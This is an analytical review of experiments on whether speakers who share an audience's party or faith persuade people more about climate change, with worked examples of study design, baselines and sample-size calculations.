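# Identity-matched messengers: evidence from climate communication and its bearing on AI risk

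## What an identity-matched messenger is and how its effect is measured

An identity-matched messenger is a speaker who shares a party, faith, ideology or other group identity with the audience, or who belongs to a group the audience admires. Examples include a Republican politician who urges Republican voters to take climate change seriously and a retired general who does the same with people who admire the armed forces. Climate campaigners in the United States have used such speakers to try to reach sceptical conservatives, and people who warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm face a similar choice about who should speak.

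Democrats and Republicans in the United States differ widely in their views on climate change. In April 2026, among registered voters, 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2026). A month earlier, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said climate change was harming people in the country a great deal or quite a bit (Pew Research Center, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, 2026). In another Pew report, *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity, and that gap has been at least 46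 points in every Pew survey since 2016.

The gap varies with the question and with the kind of Republican. Among conservative Republicans, 56% support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Among Republicans under 30, 48% think the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. A speaker may therefore have more room to persuade on some questions than on others.

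Psychologists have proposed changing the speaker as a remedy. *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors* (Fielding and Hornsey, 2016) lists "use ingroup messengers" as its first strategy. *Intergroup Conflict Over Climate Change* (Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues, 2025) includes trusted messengers among five ways to manage the conflict. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* advises scientists to stress identities they share with the public. Its example is Science Moms, a group of climate scientists who speak as mothers and whose messages ran in a $10 million advertising campaign in 2021.

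The evidence for this advice is weaker than the word "proven" implies. For Science Moms, the Academy quotes the head of the marketing firm that launched the campaign, who said that messages about people's own children tested well. That finding is mostly about content. Fielding and Hornsey cite an experiment in which a scientist explained recycled water and mentioned that she lived in the same region as her audience. Support was higher among participants who identified strongly with the region. They called for more research on whether such strategies work.

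### Why a matched speaker might persuade

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for why a matched messenger might persuade. All of them imply that a Republican arguing for climate action should persuade other Republicans. They differ on how everyone else will respond, so researchers also need to measure the effect on people outside the group.

One explanation is that people tend to judge members of their own group as more likeable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than outsiders. Fielding and Hornsey cite a 2003 experiment by Cohen, in which Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policies differently depending on which party they believed had proposed them. If this explanation is right, a Republican speaker should be more persuasive to Republicans and less persuasive to Democrats.

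Surveys of trust fit this only loosely. In the Yale and George Mason survey, conservative Republicans trusted family and friends most as a source on global warming (55%), ahead of climate scientists (44%), while liberal Democrats trusted climate scientists most (93%). The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes a similar ordering among climate sceptics, who rated "someone like me" above scientists. But liberal Democrats also trusted family and friends more than conservative Republicans did (84% to 55%), so family and friends rank first among conservatives largely because conservatives trust scientists much less than liberals do.

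A speaker's identity can also serve as a shortcut. Chaiken (1980) contrasted people who work through the arguments in a message with people who rely on easier information, such as who is speaking. The speaker's name is then a source cue, meaning information about who is speaking that can change how an audience receives an identical message. When a party leader or other prominent figure takes a public position, followers also learn where their side stands, which political scientists call an elite cue. Democrats can likewise treat a Republican label as a reason for suspicion, so a shortcut can produce much the same pattern outside the group as trust would. Unlike trust, a shortcut should matter most to people who lack the time or interest to judge the argument, and less to those who read closely.

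Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, propose that a conservative may take a liberal's call for climate policy as an attack on the kind of person he is, and that rejecting it protects his self-esteem. The same call from a fellow conservative is less threatening. Democrats who already favour climate action have little to defend, so the speaker should matter little to them. The explanation also implies that matching should help most with people whose politics are central to their self-image. Carpenter and Cruz tested this with a proposed federal tax on meat and found the reverse in their first study. Highly involved Republicans barely changed their attitudes whoever was speaking, and only the less involved responded better to a conservative source. In their second study, involvement did not significantly change the effect of matching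 on attitudes toward the tax.

Surprise works differently, because it should influence listeners of both parties. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) studied the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. Berinsky's reasoning draws on a formal model by Calvert. An adviser with a known leaning who gives his usual recommendation provides little information, because he would have given it anyway. If he recommends the opposite, the case must have been strong enough to overcome his leaning, and a listener of any party can learn from that.

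EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors* describes Berinsky's first experiment, which randomly assigned 1,701 people in May 2010 to different versions of the story. Among attentive respondents, MIT News reports, 57% rejected the rumour at first, 60% did so after a nonpartisan correction, 60% after a Democratic one and 69% after a Republican one. However, Berinsky used quotations and facts from the real debate, which gave him less control over the wording, so differences in wording may explain some of the nine-point gap between the two parties' corrections.

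In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) found a limit to the surprise effect. They had 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. Readers trusted a writer more when he argued for a rival candidate over himself. A Black writer who argued for the children of alumni over minority students surprised readers but gained no trust, perhaps because arguing against one's own group can look disloyal. In a second experiment, this kind of surprise made readers scrutinise the arguments more closely. A Republican politician who breaks with the party on climate looks more like the disloyal writer than the selfless one, unless the break also puts his own seat at risk. Surprise should therefore help him only if his arguments are good.

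### The comparison a study needs

To isolate the speaker's effect, a researcher has to change only the name attached to the text and randomly assign readers to one name or the other. The readers must include people who share the speaker's identity and people who do not. The figures below are invented and show the share of readers who agree, after reading the same article, that the government should do more about climate change.

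| Readers | Article credited to a Republican | Article credited to a Democrat | Messenger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 40% | 32% | +8 points |
| Democrats | 83% | 80% | +3 points |

The messenger effect is the difference in response when the same message carries different speakers' names. Here it is 40 − 32 = 8 points among Republicans and 83 − 80 = 3 points among Democrats. The matching effect is the messenger effect in the audience that shares the speaker's identity minus the messenger effect in the audience that doesn't, which here is 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the study had included only Republicans, the full 8 points would have looked like an effect of shared identity, even though Democrats also showed a 3-point difference.

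The lower row also helps to separate the explanations. If the Republican's name had lowered the figure among Democrats by three points instead of raising it by three, the matching effect would be 8 − (−3) = 11 points. Trust or a shortcut would produce that pattern. No difference among Democrats would fit the threat explanation. A gain of eight points in both parties would fit the surprise explanation, and the matching effect would then be zero even though the choice of speaker mattered a good deal.

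Comparing two speakers doesn't show how much each one changed agreement. That requires a no-source baseline, a group that reads the same article with no speaker named. Suppose 39% of Republicans in that group agreed. Then the co-partisan (the speaker from their own party) raised agreement by one point, and the out-partisan (the speaker from the opposing party) lowered it by seven. The practical lesson would be to avoid Democratic speakers, and recruiting Republican ones would add almost nothing. An out-partisan could have this kind of negative effect. Berinsky (2017) reports that the Democratic correction of the death-panel rumour lowered support for the health law, a case of backfire, in which a message moves its audience in the opposite direction to the one intended.

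Many experiments instead use a blank control group, whose members read nothing or something unrelated. Suppose 30% of Republicans in such a group agree. The Republican's article then has a ten-point effect, but the unsigned article has a nine-point effect, so the messenger adds only one point. Comparing the Republican's article only with the blank group measures the combined effect of text and speaker without separating them. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) pooled 396 effect sizes from 76 independent American experiments on climate attitudes, and required each to have a control condition. That is enough to test whether interventions change attitudes, but measuring what the speaker adds requires a comparison with another speaker or an unsigned copy.

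A before-and-after survey is even weaker, because opinion also changes for other reasons. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports that the share of Republicans who think the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. A campaign that ran advertisements with conservative speakers during those months, and polled Republicans before and after, could have claimed credit for the seven-point drop even if the advertisements had persuaded no one. If it had instead asked whether Republicans worry a great deal about warming, it might have reported a failure, because that share hit a record low of 6% in the same 2026 poll.

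The messenger's effect is also hard to isolate when the words change along with the speaker. If a general talks about national security and a scientist talks about the environment, the frame (the aspect of the issue that the message stresses) has changed too. In the first of Carpenter and Cruz's two studies, 651 people read an identical case for the meat tax from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation, and the organisation's politics made no more difference to readers who shared them than to readers who did not. In the second, 855 people read the case from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or an agriculture executive, in language adjusted to suit each. A matching effect on attitudes appeared, but only for the professor. The outcome had also changed, from willingness to promote the tax to opinion of it, so we cannot tell which change produced the effect.

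Seyranian, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing climate change communication*, ran the full design with a fixed text. Students at a Californian university read an article adapted from an editorial by the climatologist James Hansen, credited to either a Republican or a Democrat, and rated climate change on a seven-point scale before and after reading. Republicans moved 0.67 points with the Republican author and 0.35 with the Democratic one, a messenger effect of 0.32. Democrats moved 0.22 points with the Republican author and 0.27 with the Democratic one, a messenger effect of −0.05. The matching effect is the difference between these two messenger effects, 0.37 points.

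The matching effect of 0.32 appears to support matched speakers, but it rests on groups of only 24 and 18 Republicans. Its rough 95% margin, calculated from the published means and spreads, is half a point either way. The significant interaction that Seyranian and colleagues report doesn't establish a matching effect, because their coding effectively tests whether Republicans moved more than Democrats, whoever the author was. When the same students rated the plausibility of scientific statements about the climate, the matching effect was negative, with Republicans moving further when the author was a Democrat. Seyranian and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people look to their own side on attitudes and to outsiders on facts, but with groups this small, chance could also produce it.

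### How many people it takes

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a yes-or-no question that about half the audience answers yes, the number of people needed per group to detect a five-point difference between two speakers is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer at a base rate of 50%, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups. The whole study needs about 3,140 people.

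A matching effect is a difference between two differences, so four groups contribute error and the 2 in the sample-size formula becomes a 4. Detecting a five-point matching effect takes about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all, which is four times the total for a messenger effect of the same size. Detecting a 2.5-point matching effect takes about 50,000, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

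Five points is a generous assumption. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, estimates that climate messages change one mind for every 43 people reached, on average, or 2.3 points. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages on a large American sample. The most effective one raised belief in climate change by about three points, or about 14% of the gap between the parties. Both figures are for whole messages. The speaker's effect is not necessarily smaller, since Cohen's welfare experiment suggests that a party label can outweigh an argument. But detecting a matching effect of 2.3 points would take about 58,000 people.

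Researchers can reduce the sample they need by asking the same question before and after the message while still assigning the speaker at random. Each person's first answer then accounts for much of the variation in the second. In Seyranian and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two was 0.75 for attitudes. A correlation of that size cuts the sample needed to detect a five-point matching effect from about 12,500 to about 5,500. Carpenter and Cruz also used a pretest, but they planned their sample around a medium-sized effect and acknowledge that they could have missed small ones. Their 855 participants, split by three speakers and two parties, formed six groups of about 140. On a yes-or-no question without a pretest, a study with groups of that size could reliably detect a matching effect only if it were at least about 23 points.

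## Republican politicians as messengers on climate science and policy

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) is a widely cited test of Republican politicians as climate messengers. Benegal and Scruggs recruited 1,338 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a short news article in which James Inhofe, the Republican senator who then chaired the Senate's environment committee, called climate regulation "alarmist" and said the claim of man-made warming was untrue.

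One group read nothing more. The other three also read a correction, in which critics of Inhofe made the same points in every version. They said that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had found that human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. They added that temperatures might rise by as much as 4.8 °C and that over 90% of the scientists who had studied the question agreed that humans contributed to warming. The critics were NASA scientists and the climatologist James Hansen in one version, three Democratic members of Congress in another, and three Republican members in the third.

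Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 10, how much they agreed that scientists have reached a consensus that the earth is warming, how much they agreed that human activity is the main cause of climate change, and how important a problem climate change is.

Writing in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, Benegal and Scruggs report that the Republican correction worked best among both Republicans and independents. Its advantage over the scientists' correction was largest on the seriousness of the problem, which both groups rated as much as 15% higher after the Republican correction. The Democratic correction did only slightly better than no correction. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when Republicans rather than Democrats made the correction.

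### Why Democrats listened to a Republican

The result among Democrats favours surprise over the other three explanations for messenger effects. If trust or shortcuts explained the result, Democrats would have preferred the Democratic speakers, and if threat explained it, they would have had no preference. The response of independents also fits the surprise explanation, since they belong to neither party.

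Benegal and Scruggs favour this reading. They point out that the stance is rare among Republicans and can damage a politician's career. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his seat in a 2010 primary after calling for climate action. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* quotes the same argument. The personal risk matters because the writers who gained trust in Petty and colleagues' experiment were those who argued against their own interest, not their group's. But the published questions don't measure whether readers felt surprised or thought the speakers had taken a risk, so the explanation is only inferred from the pattern of results.

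It may also have helped that the Republicans in the article were contradicting Inhofe, a senior member of their own party, which showed readers that the party was divided. A Republican who made the same points without rebutting him might be less striking.

Only a fifth of the sample called themselves Republicans. Benegal and Scruggs also counted people who lean towards the party, and their breakdown by ideology implies about 360 Republicans on that definition, or 90 for each version of the article. With groups that small, the margin of error for a difference between two speakers is roughly 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. By chance, Democrats also made up 47% of the people who read the Republican correction but 36% of those who read the Democratic one. Since Democrats accept climate science more readily, this makes the Republican correction look more effective in any average over the whole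 sample, though not in comparisons within each party.

A pilot study in April 2015, with 969 participants, produced less clear-cut results. The denial here came from Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. These are the average answers, again out of ten.

| Readers and statement | Denial only | IPCC correction | Democratic correction | Republican correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
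| Republicans: climate change exists | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Republicans: human activity affects it | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Democrats: climate change exists | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Democrats: human activity affects it | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Republicans again responded best to Republican speakers. Among Democrats, the Republican correction outperformed the Democratic one by only 0.25 points on the first statement and 0.04 on the second, both with margins of error above 0.4. Democrats had little room to rise on the first statement, so the small gain there doesn't rule out an effect of surprise. But only the main experiment provides evidence that Democrats respond better to a Republican speaker.

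Benegal and Scruggs used real quotations in the pilot, so the wording also changed with the speaker. Only the Republican version included the line about 90% of scientists or told readers that a growing number of Republican senators had come to accept the issue. Benegal and Scruggs rewrote the corrections for the main study to remove this problem.

### A tougher comparison

In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021), Chockalingam and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They tested corrections about the threat from COVID-19, the threat from climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. Some participants read a standard correction, while others read one that cited a scientific consensus, either alone or with an endorsement from politicians of one party.

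The consensus corrections never worked better than the standard ones, even when the reader's own party endorsed them. With one exception, they did not reduce misperceptions. Readers found the corrections less credible when the other party endorsed them, and these versions may have backfired.

The two studies disagree partly because they compared Republican messengers with different baselines. In the pilot, the Republican correction raised Republicans' belief that climate change exists by 1.2 points compared with the denial alone, by 1.1 points compared with the Democratic correction, and by 0.4 points (±0.9) compared with the IPCC correction. The same data therefore support a claim of a large effect or of no clear effect, depending on the baseline. Chockalingam and colleagues used an ordinary correction, which is the right baseline for a campaigner who already has a decent factual message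 and wants to know whether recruiting a politician is worth the effort.

The baseline may not explain everything, because Benegal and Scruggs's main experiment also found that Republican politicians did better than scientists. But the audience often distrusts scientists, so a Republican politician could outperform Hansen and still be no more effective than a correction that names nobody, which Benegal and Scruggs did not test.

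The corrections also differed in content. All of Benegal and Scruggs's corrections cited the consensus, while Chockalingam and colleagues found that citing it was generally ineffective. If a message has no effect by itself, a co-partisan messenger has little to strengthen.

Consensus messages reliably raise people's estimates of scientific agreement but have less certain effects on their other climate attitudes, as Rode and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. One of Benegal and Scruggs's three questions asked about scientific agreement, which the correction had just described. Critics of this kind of research suspect that participants may just remember the message or give the answer they think the researcher wants. A later preprint, *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, argues in response that consensus messages do correct misperceptions. The criticism is weaker against a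 comparison between speakers, since every group read the same facts. It is weakest for the question about seriousness, which the correction didn't answer and on which the Republican speakers had their largest advantage over scientists.

The two studies also differ in date and subject. Benegal and Scruggs's participants read about a dispute inside the Republican Party before the 2016 election. Chockalingam and colleagues ran their study during the pandemic and included two health questions on which a politician's endorsement might mean something different.

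Their possible backfire effect should be treated with caution. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that researchers and journalists exaggerated how often corrections backfire, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least slightly more accurate. The loss of credibility is more plausible, and trust explains it better than surprise does. The two findings could still be compatible, because Republicans expect a Democrat to endorse climate science and so have no reason to find him more credible than usual when he does. Benegal and Scruggs's account would face a serious problem if Democrats found a Republican less credible for endorsing climate science.

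### When the parties take sides on a policy

A politician can also endorse a bill, which gives followers a position to adopt without any argument about the science. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, studied this with Initiative 732, a 2016 ballot measure in Washington State that would have taxed carbon emissions and cut other taxes to compensate. The measure had both supporters and opponents among politicians and organisations on the left and on the right, so the researchers could vary the endorsements without inventing any. They showed some of their 504 prospective voters a list of Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and showed others Republican supporters and Democratic opponents. A second, preregistered study had 1,178 participants.

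Democrats supported the tax more than Republicans did in both conditions, but the gap was wider when the endorsement came from Democrats. Neither knowing about the policy nor believing in climate change protected people from this influence. The parties were further apart among people who knew more about the policy, which fits poorly with the shortcut explanation, since it implies that party labels should matter most to people who know least.

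*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018), by the same researchers, reports the size of the effect for each party in a separate national experiment with 1,056 people in 2014. Some participants read about a carbon tax with offsetting tax cuts, which had some conservative backing. Others read about cap-and-trade, long associated with Democrats, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Half of each group read that House Republicans had proposed the policy and Democrats opposed it, and the other half read the reverse. Participants were told that support was 95% in one party and 10% in the other, according to *Republicans and Democrats agree on climate change* (Leachman, 2018).

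The table shows the share of each party's voters who supported the policy, as reported in Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman's (2018) reply to a commentary on their paper.

| Respondents | Republicans propose, Democrats oppose | Democrats propose, Republicans oppose | Messenger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 68% | 49% | +19 points |
| Democrats | 68% | 83% | −15 points |

The matching effect is 19 − (−15) = 34 points, give or take about 12. This is several times the effect of a typical climate message, and large enough for a sample of this size to detect easily. The sponsor's effect did not differ between cap-and-trade and the carbon tax. The sponsor also changed people's willingness to email their representative in support of the policy. Among Republicans, 30% were willing when their own party proposed it and 22% when Democrats did. Among Democrats, 43% were willing when their own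 party proposed it and 30% when Republicans did.

With a Republican sponsor, 68% of each party supported the policy. The gap between the parties closed because support rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. In an electorate with equal numbers of each, total support would therefore be only slightly higher with a Republican sponsor (68%) than with a Democratic one (66%).

These numbers don't measure what a campaign would gain by recruiting a Republican politician. The experiment always paired one party's support with the other party's opposition, and no participant saw the policy without a sponsor, so the 19-point difference among Republicans could come from following their own leaders, rejecting the Democrats, or both. A statement that nearly the whole party supports a bill is also a far stronger elite cue than support from a single senator who breaks with the party. Bolsen, Palm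 and Kingsland's tests of Republican leaders alongside military speakers are closer to the choice a campaign usually faces.

Belief in climate change accounted for about 35% of the variation in support for the policies, while a match between the sponsor's party and the voter's accounted for about 4% of the remaining variation. A Republican who thinks climate change is a myth is unlikely to back a carbon tax just because his party proposed it, although the party's position can sway many people who are less sure.

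Persuasion is harder still in a real campaign, where voters hear from many sources and opponents can talk about energy prices. Initiative 732 won about 41% of the vote, according to the campaign's founder, who writes as the Stand-Up Economist, and its opponents included the Sierra Club, a leading environmental group. He also summarises a study by Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, which estimates that the campaigns over Initiative 732 and a second carbon tax vote in 2018 reduced support by 20 percentage points.

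### What people think their own side believes

In the national experiment, 86% thought that a policy's content should influence them more than the parties' positions. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that party leaders sway people anyway by changing what people expect from ordinary members of their own party.

To test this, they asked participants to predict how the average Democrat and the average Republican would react to the same proposal, on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants expected the average Republican to oppose a Democratic proposal, at −0.82, but the real average was close to neutral, at −0.07. They expected Democrats to be neutral about a Republican proposal, at −0.05, but Democrats leaned towards it, at 0.85. People do react to a proposal's sponsor, but much less than others expect.

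Inglis told the researchers how this can silence people. When he spoke about climate change at a Republican meeting in Utah, nobody asked a question in public, but people told him privately that something had to be done. He blamed the "loudmouth" in every crowd who attacks anyone who admits to such views.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Among Republicans, a Republican sponsor raised support by 0.74 points on the same scale, and the estimated effect through their expectations of other Republicans was 1.11 points. Among Democrats, a Republican sponsor reduced support by 0.60 points, and the estimated effect through their expectations of other Democrats was -0.89 points. Expectations about the other party mattered much less. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman,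 2021) reports that the sponsor no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included these expectations.

They also rightly call that conclusion tentative. They randomly assigned the sponsor but couldn't do the same for what people expected their fellow partisans to think. A Republican who likes a proposal may assume that other Republicans like it too. This would inflate the estimate of how much of the effect passes through expectations, and it could explain why that part comes out larger than the whole effect.

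Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy*, avoided this problem by assigning the expectations. They showed 217 people a chart from an imaginary national survey. In some versions about 80% of a party's voters gave climate policy high priority, and in others about 20% did. They varied the figure for each party separately, which the sponsorship experiments had not done. Participants then rated how high a priority climate policy should be, from −3 to +3.

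They gave it an average of 1.59 when their own party's voters prioritised it and 0.96 when those voters did not. The other party's figure made no significant difference. This is better evidence that perceived norms (people's sense of what their group typically thinks) can change opinion. But the study had only 18 to 22 Republicans in each condition. The effect was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, and the difference between the two effects was not significant. The study also measured priority rather than support and involved no politicians, so it leaves open whether leaders' endorsements work by changing perceived norms.

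*The connections—and misconnections—between the public and politicians over climate policy* (Sherman and Van Boven, 2023) reviews evidence that Americans greatly underestimate how many others support climate policy, and that this can weaken their own support. If Republicans believe the polls, accurate polling might have some of the effect of an endorsement, and a campaign might not need a politician at all.

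### Policy support compared with beliefs about science

None of these experiments directly shows whether party endorsements change policy support more than they change beliefs about the science. Benegal and Scruggs did not ask about policy, and Van Boven and colleagues measured climate beliefs before revealing the sponsor, so the sponsor could not have affected those beliefs. The effects can be roughly compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

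Replacing a Democratic sponsor with a Republican one raised Republicans' policy support by about 0.4 standard deviations. In Benegal and Scruggs's pilot, replacing a Democratic speaker with a Republican one raised Republicans' belief that climate change exists by almost 0.5 standard deviations and their belief in a human influence by about 0.3. I estimated these effects from published averages and regression results. The pilot's wording was uneven.

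 They give no sign that Republicans follow their party more readily on policy than on facts.

The results for policy and science differ more clearly among Democrats. A Republican sponsor lowered their support for a policy by about 0.4 standard deviations, while a Republican speaker either left their beliefs about the science unchanged or slightly strengthened them. Democrats in the policy experiments, unlike those in the science experiments, were also told that their own leaders opposed the policy. That opposition may have lowered their support more than the Republican sponsor did.

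Endorsements from both parties might avoid the loss. In an Australian experiment that Van Boven and Sherman describe, Green and conservative voters moved closer on emissions trading after learning that the leaders of both main parties supported it. Cole and colleagues also found that people gave climate policy the highest priority when the chart showed both parties' voters prioritizing it, with an average of 1.74 compared with 1.12 across the other versions.

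## An evangelical scientist lecturing at evangelical colleges

Campaigners have also tried to match speakers to audiences by faith. A prominent example is Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University and a lead author of the US government's National Climate Assessment. She is an evangelical Christian married to a pastor, according to the Vatican Observatory's *One of America's top climate scientists is an evangelical Christian*. She later appeared in New Climate Voices, an advertising campaign aimed at Republicans. Two studies measured how students at evangelical colleges responded to one of her lectures.

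Evangelicals are Protestants who emphasise personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. About a quarter of Americans describe themselves as evangelical. In Pew Research Center's *Religion and views on the environment* (2025), 28% of evangelical Protestants attributed warming mostly to human activity, compared with 48% of all adults. The figure for all adults was still 48% in May 2026, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*.

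Beliefs about God and nature don't obviously explain the gap. In the same Pew survey, 91% of evangelical Protestants agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth, compared with 66% of all adults. Yet only 44% of evangelical Protestants thought stricter environmental regulation was worth the cost, compared with 60% of all adults.

Pew's researchers think party matters more than religion here, and evangelicals are mostly Republican. In October 2026, white evangelicals and white Catholics were the only religious groups whose registered voters preferred Republican candidates for the House, as Smith (2026) reports in *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences*. But party may not fully explain evangelicals' views, since Lowe and colleagues (2022) cite research in which evangelicals disproportionately opposed climate and environmental policies even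 after controlling for party. If party is the main obstacle, a speaker who shares the audience's faith but not their party matches them on the less important identity.

### The lecture at Houghton College

Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, studied 88 undergraduates at Houghton College in New York State. One group attended Katharine Hayhoe's lecture in person, another watched a recording, and a third watched a version of the recording without the material on common misconceptions about climate change. The second author, Doug Hayhoe, is Katharine's father and was also the lead author of the later study.

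According to Dana Nuccitelli's account on the climate website Skeptical Science (dana1981, 2017), versions of the lecture lasted between 33 and 53 minutes, of which about six dealt with ethics based on theology. Hayhoe began by distinguishing faith, which concerns spiritual matters, from science, which rests on observation. About half the students called themselves conservatives and Republicans, and 28% called themselves liberals and Democrats. Evangelicals made up 63% of the students, and most of the others belonged to other Christian denominations.

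The students answered the same questions before and after the lecture. The table shows how many moved towards accepting climate science or taking the problem more seriously.

| Question | Share of students who moved |
|---|---|
| Is global warming happening? | 48% |
| Are humans causing it? | 39% |
| Do scientists agree about it? | 27% |
| How worried are you? | 52% |
| How much harm will it do? | 67% |
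| How high a priority should it be? | 55% |

These figures count every student who moved at all, so a student who went from "somewhat sure" to "very sure" counts as much as one who changed sides. The movement was real. People often answer a question slightly differently the second time, but random changes would go in both directions, and most of the remaining students gave the same answer twice. The question about harm covered several groups of people, which gave students more chances to move and may explain why its figure is the highest.

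Webb and Hayhoe found no significant difference between the live and recorded lectures, or between the recordings with and without the misconceptions. A video may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a visit at a college with a small budget, but the study could have missed a large difference. If the three groups were equal, each had about 29 students. On a question where half the students moved, the shares who moved under two versions would have had to differ by about 37 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

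### The same lecture at three colleges

Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb (2019), in *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, extended the test to undergraduates at Dallas Baptist University in Texas and Tyndale University College in Toronto. They used a recording of the lecture that Katharine Hayhoe gave at Houghton in February 2015. The students answered six questions from Global Warming's Six Americas, a questionnaire that sorts people by their attitudes to climate change, including whether warming was happening, whether its cause was natural or human, whether it was harmful and whether it worried them. They also described their politics and theology.

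At all three colleges, answers to almost every question moved significantly towards climate science. At Dallas Baptist, whose students were the most conservative, the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). That net gain equals almost three-quarters of the students who hadn't thought so beforehand. The share who were worried about warming rose from below 50% to over 70%.

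Physics World says the change at Dallas Baptist was the largest of the three. Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb claim only that the most conservative students gained as much as the others. Either version is encouraging for campaigners, who might have expected conservatives to resist most. But students who start out sceptical have more room to move, so equal gains don't show that they were equally easy to persuade.

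A gain of 36 points is about twelve times the gain from the best message in the megastudy of widely cited climate messages. Half an hour or more with a skilled lecturer should have a larger effect than a short text, but a gain this far above the usual range is a reason to suspect that the before-and-after comparison exaggerated the effect.

The students at Dallas Baptist took the survey again a month later. Their answers to most of the questions were still significantly closer to climate science than before the lecture. This is useful evidence that some of the lecture's effect lasted, but it doesn't show that all of it did, because a gain can shrink considerably and remain statistically significant.

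The two papers also share data. The 2019 paper reused the data Webb had collected at Houghton for his master's degree and added data from the other two colleges, according to Wellsville Regional News (2019). The Houghton results should therefore count only once as evidence.

### Removing the Christian content

Some students in the 2019 study watched a longer lecture with a Christian framework, while others watched a shorter one with only the climate science. Students who watched the shorter lecture gained at least as much, except on one question about Christian responsibility, which the Christian material addressed directly.

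Some advocates have reported the opposite. Blessed Tomorrow's *Trusted Messengers, Trusted Messages*, a page for religious climate campaigners, states that students who saw the Christian version accepted climate change at significantly higher rates, and attributes the rise from 51% to 87% to that version. A campaigner who relied on this account might spend time writing biblical arguments, though the study gives little reason to think they are needed.

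Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb suggest that the setting, meaning the evangelical college and the faculty member who sponsored the lecture, may matter more than the framing. Doug Hayhoe told Physics World that an equally gifted scientist who was not known as an evangelical might do just as well with an evangelical host. His explanation differs from the article's headline, which credits an "evangelical source".

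The theory is plausible, but neither study tested it. Every student took part through an evangelical college, so there was no other setting to compare. The scientific information alone could have produced the gains, so the fact that the framing made little difference doesn't show that the setting mattered. The framing test also provides little evidence about the speaker's effect. Katharine Hayhoe gave both versions, and students who watched the shorter one may have known that she was an evangelical or guessed it because their college was showing her lecture.

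If Doug Hayhoe is right, campaigners need willing hosts more than they need evangelical scientists. Surveys disagree about how many willing hosts there are. The Daily Climate's *Most Christian leaders believe in climate change, but few talk about it* describes a survey of 1,600 Christian leaders in which over 80% of the evangelical or fundamentalist ones accepted that humans cause climate change. Half of all the leaders had never spoken about it in church, and a separate survey found that most American Christians wrongly assumed their leaders didn't believe in it. But Baptist News Global compares another survey, Clergy in America, with PRRI's 2023 finding that 31% of white evangelical Protestants think humans cause climate change, and concludes that evangelical clergy are even more likely than their congregants to deny it.

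### Whether the speaker had to be an evangelical

No students in these studies heard the same lecture from an outsider, and no group took both surveys without hearing a climate lecture. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of the information, the speaker, the college's endorsement and anything else that affected the second set of answers. They provide no separate estimate of how much the speaker mattered, or how much it mattered that the speaker was evangelical. This means they can't test the popular reading that evangelicals changed their minds because a fellow evangelical was speaking.

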